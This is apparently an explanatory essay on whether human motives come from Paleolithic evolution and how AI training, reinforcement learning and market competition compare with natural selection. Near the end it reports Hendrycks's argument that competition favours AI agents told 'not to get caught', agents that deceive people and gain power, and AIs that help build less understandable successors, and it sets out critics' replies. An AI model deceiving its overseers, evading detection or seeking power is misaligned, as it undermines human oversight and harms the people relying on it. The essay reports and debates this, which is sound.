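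*Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality* dates many other changes to between 700,000 and 40,000 years ago. Its list of traits includes slower development, better tools and the habitual use of fire. It separately lists inferences, including social norms, guilt, embarrassment, pride, and child-rearing shared among parents, grandparents and friends. The separation makes sense because guilt doesn't leave physical evidence the way a hearth does. Some of the inferences are also disputed. Foley thinks women usually left their relatives to join a man's group and so had few kin to help them, while the cooperation review suggests couples could live with either partner's relatives.

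It is also unclear whether humans evolved motives to teach and follow norms. People everywhere teach, and even three-year-olds object when somebody plays a new game wrongly, but a universal habit may come from culture as well as from genes. A child who grows up among people who correct her will learn to correct others. Evolution may have added a specific wish to conform, or it may have given humans better learning and a stronger version of an old primate desire for company, which then led to norms.

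When people conclude that AI lacks human motives, they usually mean the drives for survival, dominance and care, which existed long before anyone made a stone tool. But the Paleolithic may have changed these drives considerably. *Whither dominance?* describes and criticises a traditional account in which hunter-gatherers ganged up on would-be leaders for hundreds of thousands of years, and dominance became less important to humans. If this account is right, Stone Age life weakened the drive for dominance, although people now call it a Stone Age instinct.

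### How fast selection works

The number of generations determines whether the Paleolithic was long enough to create a motive and whether the time since then has been too short. Our genus, *Homo*, began roughly 2.5 million years ago, which is 100,000 generations at 25 years each. Farming began 10,000 years ago, which is 400 generations.

Suppose a mutation produces a new variant of a gene, and each copy raises the number of surviving offspring by a fraction *s*. If *p* is the variant's share of all copies of that gene, its odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), grow by a factor of about 1 + *s* in each generation, which means that the logarithm of the odds rises by about *s*. In a breeding population of *N* people, who have two copies each, the variant starts as one copy in 2*N*, with log odds of about −ln(2*N*). When only one copy of the old version is left, the log odds are about +ln(2*N*). The variant has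 to climb 2 ln(2*N*) at a rate of *s* per generation, so

generations needed ≈ (2/*s*) ln(2*N*)

Geneticists often use 10,000 for *N* in early humans. With an advantage of 1 per cent, the formula gives (2/0.01) × 9.9, or about 2,000 generations, which is 50,000 years. With an advantage of 5 per cent, which is very large by evolutionary standards, it gives about 400 generations, or 10,000 years. The Paleolithic was therefore long enough for about fifty of the slower changes to spread one after another, and for many more if they overlapped. The time since farming began is long enough for one of the faster changes.

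The formula leaves out chance. Most new variants disappear within a few generations because the few people who carry them happen to have no children, or pass on the other copy. A variant with a 1 per cent advantage has only about a 2 per cent chance of becoming established.

It also describes a single new mutation, whereas most psychological traits depend on thousands of variants that are already common. Selection can change such a trait without a new mutation and without spreading any variant to the whole population. If 1,000 variants, each at a frequency of 50 per cent, together accounted for half the variation in how cautious people are, each copy would add about 0.03 standard deviations of caution. If selection then raised the frequency of every variant to 51 per cent, the change at any single gene would be too small to notice, but the population's average caution would rise by 1,000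 × 2 × 0.01 × 0.03, or about 0.6 standard deviations.

So the time since the Paleolithic is long enough for evolution to make people noticeably more or less cautious, but much less likely to be long enough for it to build caution from nothing. A new drive needs a detector, a connection to whatever generates reward, and a way to switch off, and each may take several mutations that are useful only once the earlier ones are in place. Changes in the frequency of existing genetic variants can strengthen or weaken only a drive that already exists.

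### Selection in the last 10,000 years

Geneticists can now trace some of this change in ancient DNA. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026), from the geneticist David Reich's group at Harvard, analyzed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, along with 6,438 living people. For each of 9.7 million variants, the researchers used how everyone in the sample was related to predict how common the variant should have been in each person's population, then tested whether knowing when the person lived improved the prediction. If it did, the variant had probably become more or less common because of selection, rather than because one people had replaced another.

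Akbari and colleagues found 479 places in the genome where the probability of selection was above 99 per cent. No earlier study of this kind had found more than 21. Counting weaker signals, they estimate more than 3,800 separate episodes of selection. The frequency of one variant that greatly raises the risk of coeliac disease rose from almost zero to about 20 per cent in 4,000 years, presumably because it protected people against some infection.

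The typical effect was modest, with a median *s* of 0.86 per cent. This figure compares people with two copies of a variant to people with none, so each copy has about half that effect. Over 10,000 years, selection of this strength would raise a variant from 5 per cent to about 19 per cent. The variant would need well over 100,000 years of steady selection to spread to everyone, and selection was often unsteady. One variant that makes people vulnerable to tuberculosis rose to about 9 per cent and then, from around 3,000 years ago, fell to 3 per cent. Such reversals help to explain why variants that spread to the whole population appear to be rare in earlier human evolution.

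The findings about behaviour need the most care. The 479 strongest signals include a disproportionate number of variants that affect blood, immunity and inflammation, but no detectable excess of variants for psychiatric or behavioural traits. To look for fainter effects, Akbari and colleagues used polygenic scores, which add up many variants, weighted by how strongly each is associated with a trait in people today. Over 10,000 years, the average score for schizophrenia fell by 0.74 standard deviations, while the score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 and the score for household income rose by 1.12. Most of the rise in those last two scores happened more than about 2,000 years ago.

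Household incomes and intelligence tests did not exist in Neolithic Anatolia, so selection must have acted on something else, and Akbari and colleagues say they don't know what. The variants associated with higher test scores overlap heavily with those that lower the risk of type 2 diabetes, so the advantage may have had more to do with metabolism than with thinking. Genetic scores for brain volume showed no trend.

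Mixing between populations can also look like selection. The dramatic apparent change in the score for height disappears after correcting for ancestry. The result for years of schooling held up when checked using effects measured in East Asians, whose population history is different, and held up more weakly when checked within families. The result is probably real, but "selection for schooling" would be an inaccurate description of it.

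The findings above all concern one part of the world. In *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (2026), Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson tested DNA from 7,244 people from Europe, East Asia, South Asia, Africa and the Americas and found 31 significant signals of selection. The smaller number is probably due in part to the smaller sample and different methods, so it doesn't show that selection was weaker elsewhere. Researchers also can't extend the method back through the Paleolithic. In The Debrief's *10000 years of human evolution reveals natural selection is accelerating* (2026), Reich calls the period from one to two million years ago the most important in human evolution and accepts that ancient DNA can't reach it.

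### What a "Stone Age mind" can mean

Tooby and Cosmides argued that natural selection had finished assembling the complicated parts of the mind before farming began, and the arithmetic mostly supports them. The four hundred generations since then could have adjusted a drive but are unlikely to have produced a new one, so people today probably have the same set of drives as people 12,000 years ago, at somewhat different strengths. The slogan that our skulls house a Stone Age mind is wrong if it means that human motives originated in the Stone Age or that evolution stopped when farming began, but their argument depends on neither claim. Hunger and fear are hundreds of millions of years older than the Stone Age, and the love of company is tens of millions of years older.

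This doesn't affect Zador's and LeCun's arguments, which rely only on the broad reading of Ancestry. It is more of a problem for anyone who thinks the Paleolithic in particular gave humans something that AI lacks. The best candidates are norm-following, teaching and cooperation with strangers, but these are also the motives for which it is hardest to tell whether children inherit or learn them.

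## Tests of ancestral explanations of human behaviour

Nobody can observe what our ancestors wanted, so psychologists who ask whether people inherit a motive have to work backwards from living people. *Evolutionary Psychology and Normal Science* describes the usual method. Researchers choose a problem that our ancestors probably faced, infer what kind of mechanism would have solved it, then test the predictions and compare them with other explanations. A convincing case would pass five tests:

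1. Design: the trait suits the ancestral problem too closely to be a likely accident or side effect.
2. Universality: it develops in nearly everyone, or nearly everyone of one sex, in very different societies.
3. Early appearance: it develops before children have had much chance to learn it.
4. New prediction: the evolutionary hypothesis led researchers to something that nobody already knew.
5. Rivals: other explanations, especially learning, predict something different and turn out to be wrong.

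The first three tests are easier to pass than they look. ProSocial World's *Is evolutionary psychology impossible* describes an imaginary world where nearly everyone can read and people have forgotten that anyone ever couldn't. Psychologists there would find that reading is complex, useful and universal, and might wrongly conclude that it is an adaptation. An adaptation also doesn't have to appear early in life, since people inherit puberty but reach it late. The last two tests deserve more weight, because making up an evolutionary story for a familiar fact is much easier than predicting an odd one.

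### Fear of snakes

Rhesus monkeys born in the wild are usually terrified of snakes, while those born in laboratories usually aren't. In 1984 Susan Mineka, Michael Cook and their colleagues let six young laboratory-born monkeys watch their wild-born parents react to snakes. Five of the six quickly became intensely afraid, and they were still afraid three months later. So monkeys learn this fear, but that doesn't rule out a role for inheritance.

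Cook and Mineka then tested whether monkeys would learn to fear anything in this way. They edited videotapes so that a frightened monkey seemed to be reacting to either a toy snake or artificial flowers. Laboratory-born monkeys that watched the snake version became afraid of toy snakes, but those that watched the flower version did not become afraid of flowers. In a similar experiment, monkeys learned to fear a toy crocodile but not a toy rabbit. To check whether flowers were just harder to notice or remember, the researchers also used the snake and flower images in puzzles with a food reward, and monkeys solved both kinds at about the same rate. Since these monkeys had grown up without snakes or crocodiles, they had probably inherited a readiness to learn some fears more easily than others. A mouse, by contrast, runs from a dark disc overhead without having seen another mouse do so.

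Human babies may have a similar readiness. In 2009 Judy DeLoache and Vanessa LoBue reported that babies of nine or ten months reacted no differently to films of snakes than to films of other animals. But babies aged 7 to 18 months looked at the snakes longer when they heard a frightened voice than when they heard a happy one. This difference disappeared with still photographs.

Hoehl, Hellmer and colleagues (2017), in *Itsy Bitsy Spider…*, did find an effect with still pictures. Six-month-olds' pupils widened more at snakes than at fish, and more at spiders than at flowers. They interpret this as a sign of arousal that supports an evolved readiness to fear these animals. Denzer (2018), commenting on the study, disputes the link between wide pupils and fear. He also disputes the assumption that these animals threatened early humans and other primates, saying the study offers no zoological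 or fossil evidence for it. This second objection is more serious for spiders than for snakes, which still kill roughly 100,000 people a year. The human evidence is therefore suggestive, but the case rests mainly on the evidence from monkeys.

### How people recognise a brother or sister

In 1891 the Finnish social scientist Edward Westermarck proposed that children who grow up together become sexually averse to each other as adults. Researchers later tested his idea on unrelated people who had grown up together. Children raised in the same communal nursery on an Israeli kibbutz rarely married each other. Some Taiwanese families used to adopt a baby girl as a future wife for their son, and these couples had fewer children and more divorces than other couples. Their families wanted the marriages to succeed, so a taboo doesn't easily explain these outcomes.

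Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, proposed a more detailed mechanism, in which the mind estimates how closely related we are to each person we know. This estimate then affects how much we help that person and how much the idea of sex with them disgusts us. Seeing one's own mother care for a newborn is excellent evidence that the baby is a sibling, but only an older child can see this, so a younger child has to rely on weaker evidence, such as how many years the two lived together while growing up. The mechanism leads to the unusual prediction that years together should have much less effect, or none, on people who saw their mother caring for the baby.

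Lieberman and her colleagues tested this in surveys of more than 600 people. Among people without the maternal cue, more years together went with more help for the sibling, more disgust at the thought of sex with the sibling, and stronger moral objections to incest between other people. Among people with the cue, years together predicted none of these. In 128 pairs in which an older sibling described a younger one, the maternal cue correlated with helping at 0.32, and at 0.22 after the researchers controlled for years together. The correlation between years together and helping fell from 0.24 to 0.04 when they controlled for the maternal cue.

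They also tested some rival explanations. People's moral objections to incest were related only to years lived with a sibling of the opposite sex. If those years were just a sign of a stable or traditional family, the sibling's sex shouldn't matter. Years together also predicted helping and aversion in people who believed the sibling was adopted or a stepsibling.

Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues (2016), in *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures*, repeated the part about helping in six samples from the United States, Belgium, Argentina and Dominica. The Dominican sample came from a coastal village of about 600 people where only half the homes had electricity. In Hawaii, 122 students said how willing they would be to lend or give each sibling $1,000, donate a kidney, or interrupt their own lives for a year to pay for the sibling's education.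 If *Y* is years together and *M* is 1 for people with the maternal cue and 0 for everyone else, the results fit this formula, in which 0 is the average willingness to help:

help = −0.93 + 0.07*Y* + 1.51*M* − 0.09*YM*

Without the maternal cue, the predicted score rises from −0.58 after 5 years together to +0.12 after 15. With the cue, it falls from +0.48 to +0.28 over the same range. The same pattern appeared in five of the six samples, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.63 for people without the cue. In Argentina, the correlation was only 0.19 and could have been due to chance.

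This is an impressive result, but Lieberman co-authored both the original study and the replications, and other researchers have had mixed results. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* reports the reverse of one of the original findings. In its small sample, aversion was related to years lived with a same-sex sibling but not with an opposite-sex sibling. Luo (2011), in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, found that among men without the maternal cue, those with a sister within about three years of their own age tended to have stronger aversion. This suggests that early childhood matters most, whereas Lieberman and her colleagues thought the total number of years did.

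Most of this research asks people what they feel or would do. Babchishin, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Characteristics and risk factors for sibling incest*, asked 1,863 adults what had happened, and 13 per cent reported some sexual contact with a sibling. Each step up the scale of closeness in early childhood was associated with 17 per cent lower odds of contact. This link disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors, including disgust and sexual interest. But in Westermarck's theory, closeness works by changing these feelings, so controlling for them would hide its effect. The maternal cue is a bigger problem for the theory, because it made no clear difference even before any controls. The sample was self-selected, and much of the contact was between children, with curiosity and games given as the main reasons, so the result may reveal little about adult desire. It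 should still lower our confidence in the more detailed mechanism.

### Catching people who cheat

In the selection task, which the British psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, people choose which cards to turn over to find out whether a rule has been broken. Suppose a community centre serves soup on the rule "If you take soup, you put £2 in the tin." Each of four cards shows what a visitor took on one side and whether they paid on the other. The visible sides read "soup", "no soup", "paid" and "didn't pay". The cards to turn over are "soup" and "didn't pay", and most people get puzzles like this right. But if the rule is "If a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other", usually fewer than a quarter choose correctly, even though the two rules have the same logical form.

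In 1989 Leda Cosmides proposed that people have an evolved ability to detect cheats, meaning those who take a benefit without meeting its conditions. Without such an ability, cooperation between unrelated people would be hard to sustain. She asked students which cards they would turn over to check whether a rule had been broken. To rule out familiarity with the rule as an explanation, she invented a culture in which only men with tattooed faces were allowed to eat cassava root. About three-quarters of the students chose the right cards, compared with about a fifth for an equally strange rule that only described what people did.

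She also reversed the rule. If the community centre's rule becomes "If you put £2 in the tin, you take soup", the logically correct cards to turn over are "paid" and "no soup". But someone looking for cheats would still turn over "soup" and "didn't pay", and most people did this with rules of this sort. The result confirmed a new prediction and ruled out the idea that a social setting simply helps people to reason logically.

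According to the main rival explanations, people are responding to something more general than cheating. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak argued in 1985 that people learn to reason about permission of any kind from years of being told what they may do. The philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out that the two sorts of puzzle also set different tasks. People have to check whether the vowel rule is true, but they take the soup rule for granted and check whether anyone broke it, which naturally directs attention to people who took soup or didn't pay. In 1995 Dan Sperber and his colleagues wrote rules that had nothing to do with cheating but made the possible exception easy to think of, and many more people than usual chose the right cards.

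Cosmides and her colleagues have some good replies. In experiments they published in 2010, people found fewer violations when the rule-breaker had nothing to gain or had made an innocent mistake, although the rule was still about permission. A man with damage to parts of the brain involved in emotion and social judgement solved 70 per cent of puzzles about safety precautions but only 39 per cent of those about cheating. Shiwiar villagers in the Ecuadorian Amazon spotted cheats about as well as Harvard students did. But one patient is weak evidence, and children can learn that cheats matter wherever people share food or work. Even three-year-olds can point out a child who is breaking a rule about wearing a coat outdoors, though they have heard many such rules by then. So people probably think about cheating in a special way, but the experiments don't show whether they inherit this tendency.

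### What men and women want in a partner

Evolutionary psychologists predict that men and women will differ in what they look for in a partner. UT Austin's *Genders Differ Dramatically in Evolved Mate Preferences* (2015) explains the reasoning. Women bear the burden of pregnancy and breastfeeding, so those who chose partners with resources would have raised more children. Men who chose fertile partners would have had more children, so men should care more about youth and looks. Of the 19 preferences studied, five differed markedly between the sexes.

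In *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Across 45 Countries*, Walter, Conroy-Beam and colleagues (2020) surveyed 14,399 people to test whether the differences are universal. Men in the sample cared more than women about youth and attractiveness, while women cared more than men about money and preferred older partners. This is the broadest evidence of universality in any of the four cases. But these differences were common knowledge long before anyone explained them with evolution, so they pass the fourth test only weakly.

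The leading rival explanation is based on social roles. Alice Eagly and Wendy Wood argued in 1999 that women want richer partners because most societies make it harder for women to earn their own money. If so, the differences should shrink as men and women become more equal. Walter and colleagues found that couples are closer in age in more equal countries, but equality didn't reliably predict the size of the other differences. That counts against the simplest version of the theory, but even the most equal countries haven't been equal for long, and children there still grow up with older ideas about men and money.

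People's stated ideals for a partner also poorly predict whom they like. *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching* (Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) compared the ideals of 10,358 people in 43 countries with their opinions of particular partners or potential partners. It measured the match across 35 traits. For every standard deviation of better match, people liked the person 0.19 standard deviations more. Part of this small effect arises because nearly everybody wants someone kind and clever, so a kind and clever partner matches most people's ideals. Allowing for that reduced the effect to 0.11. For individual traits, it averaged 0.04.

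They also estimated how much each trait actually mattered to people. Both sexes underestimated the importance of looks, women more than men. Women overestimated how much they cared about earning potential, and men underestimated it. The sexes therefore differ less than their stated preferences suggest. Stated preferences might still affect whom people consider, which is hard to see in data on existing partners. But an inherited preference can affect how many children people have only if it changes what they do, so a preference that appears mainly in questionnaires is weak evidence of an adaptation.

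### Which cases are strongest

Fear of snakes is the strongest case. Cook and Mineka could control what their monkeys had seen since birth, and they ruled out the most obvious rival explanations by experiment. Sibling detection comes second because it led to a strange prediction that held in several countries, though independent teams still need to replicate the result and the link to behaviour is uncertain. Mate preferences are probably third. The sex differences are widespread and most persist in more equal societies, but they are smaller in people's actual choices than in their stated preferences. The experiments on cheating come last because, although they are more cleverly designed, rival explanations can still account for most of their results. Someone who gives more weight to new predictions might reasonably rank them above mate preferences.

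The readiness to fear snakes is the strongest case for an ancestral explanation, and also the oldest. If people and rhesus monkeys inherited it from a common ancestor, it is at least 25 million years old and did not originate in the Paleolithic. Its age helps explain why the case is strong, because part of the evidence comes from comparison with other species. Such comparison cannot help test explanations of traits that evolved only in humans, including any that evolved during the Paleolithic.

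### When an old preference meets new food

Evolutionary mismatch occurs when a trait causes harm or fails because conditions differ from those that shaped it. The usual example is a taste for sweet and fatty food. Newborns suck more eagerly on sugar water than on plain water, so this liking for sweetness is probably innate. It would have led our ancestors to ripe fruit and honey when energy was hard to find. Today it leads people to biscuits, which are cheap and always available, and many eat more than they need.

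This explanation depends on three claims: the preference for sweet and fatty food helped people in the past, or at least did no harm; something relevant has since changed; and that change causes the harm now. Evidence against any one of these claims would refute the explanation. For example, it would fail if people ate no more when such food became plentiful, or if foragers without access to shops became obese at the same rate as city dwellers.

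Hadza foragers get around 15 per cent of their calories from honey but are rarely overweight, so access to very sweet food isn't enough to make people overweight. In 2019 Kevin Hall and his colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health kept 20 adult volunteers in a research ward, where they spent two weeks on ultra-processed food and two weeks on unprocessed food and ate as much as they liked. The meals offered on both diets had the same calories, sugar, fat and fibre, but on the ultra-processed diet people ate about 500 more calories a day and gained almost a kilogram. This supports the idea that modern food causes overeating, but sugar and fat can't be the whole explanation.

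In 2012 Herman Pontzer and his colleagues reported that adult Hadza foragers use about as much energy per day as Europeans and Americans of the same size. Another popular mismatch claim, that foragers stay thin because they burn far more energy than office workers, is therefore probably wrong as an explanation of obesity.

Macrine (2026) applies the idea of mismatch to chatbots. Until recently, only living beings could hold a fluent conversation, so on this view people evolved to treat fluent replies as a sign that somebody is there. Chatbots reply fluently without a living body. Macrine predicts that the more a chatbot sounds like someone, the more people will respond to it as if it had a mind, whatever they believe about it. If telling people how chatbots work removed the response, the hypothesis would be wrong. But confirming the prediction wouldn't show that the response is inherited,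 because a child who hears only living people talk for ten years would learn the same association.

### Whether anyone can test these explanations

Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made the best-known general objection in 1979. They compared some biological traits to the spandrels of St Mark's Basilica in Venice, the tapering spaces that appear wherever a dome sits on rounded arches. These spaces are a side effect of the arches, but their mosaics fit so well that a visitor might think the architect had designed the building around them. Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists invent a purpose for every trait and, when one story fails, replace it with another without asking whether the trait has a purpose at all.

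*From computers to cultivation* argues that we could safely infer a trait's function from its form if all traits were adaptations, if we could easily say where one trait ends and another begins, and if plausible evolutionary stories were hard to invent, but that these conditions often fail. *Darwin in Mind* concludes that evolutionary reasoning about how the mind works produces hypotheses that still need testing.

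Defenders mostly agree that ancestral explanations need testing, and reply that they do test them. Saad (2020), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Psychology Offers a Rapprochement to Cultural Psychology*, says that good adaptive explanations draw on evidence from many cultures, periods and methods, and so meet a higher standard than most of science. This is truer of the best work in the field than of the average. *Why isn't everyone an evolutionary psychologist?* suggests that the field might win over more critics if it admitted more often that its hypotheses are hard to test. It also finds that only 17 per cent of the papers published in two leading journals in 2013 based their hypotheses or conclusions on the problems of Pleistocene or hunter-gatherer ancestors. Most relied on broader evolutionary principles, so the objection to ancestral explanations doesn't apply equally to the whole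 field.

The research on siblings is a good answer to Gould and Lewontin because it made a risky prediction. Lieberman and her colleagues would have been wrong if years together had mattered just as much to people with the maternal cue as to people without it. Not every explanation in the field makes such a prediction.

The philosopher David Buller, in *Adapting Minds* (2005), accepts that evolution shaped the mind but doubts that we can work out how by listing ancestral problems. The problems our ancestors faced depended partly on what they were already like. Choosing a partner is a different task for a species that forms couples than for one that doesn't. We would therefore need to know a good deal about ancestral psychology before we could describe a problem in enough detail to predict a mechanism. Buller also re-examined the field's best-known findings and argued that ordinary explanations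 fit many of them as well. He suggested, for example, that the women in studies of mate preferences, who were often well-off students, might simply have wanted men of their own class. That preference doesn't by itself explain why men in the same position care less about money.

Smith (2019), in *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?*, argues that it is not. In her view, an evolutionary explanation has to match a particular mechanism in living people with the particular ancestral mechanism it came from. Researchers must show that today's mechanism does the job for which selection favoured the ancestral one, and that it does so because of that descent. Similar behaviour isn't enough, because similar experiences can also give people similar minds. In *Why Evolutionary Psychology (Probably) Isn’t Possible* (ProSocial World, 2020), she adds that there is no correct way to divide up the mechanisms.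 "Avoiding predators" could be one problem or a hundred smaller ones, such as noticing snakes and keeping away from long grass. Maung, in *The matching problem for evolutionary psychiatry*, extends her objection to evolutionary explanations of mental illness, including those that appeal to mismatch.

*Is evolutionary psychology impossible* replies with an example from Smith's own paper. She accepts that people inherited the reflex to blink when something touches the eye, partly because all mammals and some other animals have it too. But comparing species in this way is a solution to the matching problem, and psychologists can use it whenever people and other species share a mental trait through common descent. The reply succeeds against the claim that evolutionary psychology is impossible, and it applies fairly well to snakes.

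Comparing species works less well for siblings. Many animals recognise their relatives, but they use different cues, so the ability may have evolved many times. Psychologists also can't assume that all animals needed to avoid incest. Wilcox, in *Incest Isn’t Taboo in Nature*, reports on a review of experiments which found that avoiding relatives as mates is the exception among animals. The reply acknowledges that comparison can't help with traits that only humans have. It suggests that genetics may eventually fill the gap, and gives the example of *FOXP2*, a gene whose rare mutations disrupt language. Stretches of DNA that control this gene changed unusually fast in the human line, but the gene has several functions, so selection may have favoured the changes for reasons unrelated to language.

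### What children may learn from other people

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks that many abilities people regard as human instincts come from culture. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) she argues that children learn to imitate, to work out what other people are thinking, and to use language by growing up among people who already do these things. She compares these abilities to reading. A skilled reader reads quickly and automatically, and has a patch of cortex specialised for written words, though nobody inherits a mechanism for reading. Finding a specialised mechanism in the brain therefore doesn't prove that it was inherited.

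Heyes's case is strongest for imitation. If babies inherited the ability to copy, they should be able to do it before they have had much practice. In 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and her colleagues reported on 106 babies tested four times between the ages of one and nine weeks with 11 different gestures and sounds. The babies were no more likely to stick out their tongues after seeing an adult do it than after seeing some other gesture. Heyes thinks children learn to connect what they see with what they do because adults constantly copy them and because they see their own hands move. In an experiment she published with Caroline Catmur and Vincent Walsh in 2007, people practised moving their little finger whenever they saw an index finger move, and the reverse. Watching a finger move had prepared the muscle for the same finger before training, but afterwards it prepared the muscle for the other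 one. If that connection were innate, a short training session should not have reversed it.

The most revealing evidence on mindreading and language comes from deaf children in Nicaragua. When new schools brought many of them together around 1980, they invented a sign language, and later groups of children made it richer. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported in 2009 that adults from the first group had few signs for thinking or knowing, and often failed a simple test of understanding that someone can have a false belief. Two years later, after mixing with younger signers and learning more of these signs, they did much better. This suggests that people need to learn at least part of mindreading from others, as Heyes says. But the children created a language that nobody had taught them, which is hard to explain unless people inherit some readiness for language in particular.

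Heyes thinks that human evolution made children more sociable, more interested in faces and voices, and better at learning in general, and that culture builds other abilities from these traits. If she is right, Paleolithic selection might have given people a stronger wish for company and a better memory, but not a ready-made ability to imitate or to understand minds. If an AI system lacks these abilities, that would be because nobody raised it rather than because it has no Stone Age genes.

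This would matter more for the intelligence conclusion than for the motive conclusion. Genes pass only from parents to children, but anything that can learn from people could in principle acquire cultural skills, and AI systems already learn from a vast amount of human writing. A toddler, however, also has adults who copy her faces, follow her gaze and correct her mistakes, and she cares whether they are pleased. If Heyes is right, this interest in other people is one of the few things in the process that she inherits genetically.

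## What AI training does in place of evolution

The second half of Absence is the claim that nothing in an AI system serves the function of evolved motives. Whether that is true depends on what has shaped AI systems instead of evolution. For an LLM, the main candidates are pretraining on human text, reinforcement learning, and competition between models for users.

| Process | What changes | What determines the change | What carries over |
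|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | How common each genetic variant is in a population | How many offspring survive | A genome, from parents |
| Pretraining | Every adjustable number in one network | Errors in predicting human text | The whole network |
| Reinforcement learning | The same network's tendency to act in particular ways | Task scores and people's judgements | The whole network |
| Market selection | Which models and methods companies keep and copy | Sales, usage, tests and regulation | Methods, data and sometimes the network itself |

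On paper, evolution and training look surprisingly similar. In the 1970s the biologist Russell Lande showed that when selection acts on a trait such as caution, the population's average, *z*, changes in each generation by

Δ*z* = *G* × (slope of ln *W*)

where *W* is the average number of surviving offspring, the slope is how fast ln *W* rises as *z* rises, and *G* is the amount of heritable variation in the trait. If *G* is 0.5 and the slope is 0.02, the population becomes 0.01 units more cautious. In training, each adjustable number, *w*, changes at each step by

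Δ*w* = −*η* × (slope of *L*)

where *L* is the network's error and *η* (eta) is a small step size that engineers choose. This procedure is called gradient descent. Both processes follow a slope without foresight, so a system with no evolutionary past can still come out of a process that pushed it steadily in one direction. But a population can change only if some of its members already carry the relevant variants. Gradient descent calculates how the error would change if each number were slightly different, then adjusts them all at once.

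Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign against building superintelligent AI, think the difference between AI training and evolution is important. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they estimate that gradient descent learns more from a thousand batches of text than natural selection encodes in genes in a thousand generations. A developer can also copy a trained network with everything it has learned and keep training the copy, whereas a child doesn't inherit the French her mother learned. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary mentions this inheritance of acquired traits in a warning about how fast AI could evolve.

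In October 2025, Karpathy told Patel that pretraining is a kind of "crappy evolution" because it gives a network enough to start with for reinforcement learning to work. A month later, in *The space of minds*, he wrote that an LLM gets most of its training signal from imitating human text, which makes it a "shape shifter" that can continue any kind of writing. Developers then add task rewards, and companies choose between versions partly by testing which ones bring more people back each day. He concluded that commercial evolution has shaped LLMs much more than biological evolution has. But he added that the contrast with animals is muddled because LLMs are still "reflexively digesting human artifacts", which is why he has called them ghosts or spirits.

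Reinforcement learning most closely resembles the way drives work in the brain, because developers supply the reward function, as steering circuits do in Byrnes's account. But the woman's hypothalamus will reward her for eating as long as she lives, whereas developers usually apply the reward function to an LLM only during training. After that, people use the model with its parameters fixed, and an agent that keeps looking for onions gets no score for finding them. Training can therefore leave a system with a lasting tendency to pursue something that is no longer rewarded, a little like Allport's sailor, who longed for the sea long after he had stopped needing the wages.

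### Whether the market breeds AI or lets it run wild

Competition between models is the process most like natural selection. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection is likely to become a dominant force in that competition. He relies on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: individuals differ, they pass on their traits, and some traits lead to more copies than others. These conditions don't mention DNA or life, and AI models meet them, because models differ, developers copy and build on the good ones, and some spread much more widely than others.

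Hendrycks imagines one company that tells its AI agents never to break the law and a rival that tells its agents not to get caught. The rival's agents have all the same options and a few more, so on average they should do better, and other companies will copy them. For similar reasons, he expects competition to favour agents that deceive people and gain power. He argues that it wouldn't be enough for some developers to build altruistic agents, because less altruistic ones would outcompete them. He also thinks this could happen fast, since many generations of AI might pass in a few minutes.

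This argument uses "selfish" in an unusual sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks co-wrote, applies the word to traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI that helps engineers build a more intelligent but less understandable successor would count as selfish, even if it wanted nothing for itself. So Hendrycks could be right about where competition leads without having shown that AI systems will acquire anything like an animal's drives.

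In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfish AI follows. They point out that dog breeding meets the conditions too, yet many breeds are gentle and obedient because people stopped aggressive dogs from having puppies. They argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that are true only of undirected selection. They also use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. AI companies borrow ideas from competitors, for instance, so their products don't form separate family lines, and engineers often make large, deliberate changes. In their view, the most important respect is whether intelligent agents choose what survives.

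Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. By this standard, Boudry and Friederich consider today's AI domesticated, because people decide which models to train, release and withdraw. They don't claim that domesticated AI is safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, in *Engineering and Responsibility* (2025), objects to biological metaphors for things that people engineer, because engineers are responsible for the results in a way that we aren't for the results of true evolution.

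Boudry and Friederich also argue that competition doesn't have to make a technology more dangerous. Flying has become much safer although airlines compete fiercely, partly because passengers avoid airlines that crash. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, for example, contributed to its bankruptcy. They admit that AI has many more uses than an aircraft or a nuclear reactor, and that its makers understand it less well. They compare this limited understanding to that of plant breeders before genetics, who sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

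Two biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, consider this too reassuring. Their 2026 paper *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from the environment. An ecosystem scenario has already occurred on a small scale. In the 1990s the ecologist Tom Ray wrote Tierra, a virtual world in which short programs copied themselves, with occasional errors, and competed for memory and processing time. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* describes how shorter, faster-copying programs took over, followed by parasites that relied on other programs to reproduce, and then by parasites of the parasites. Ray hadn't designed any of them. Both sides of this debate agree that blind selection can produce selfish strategies in software.

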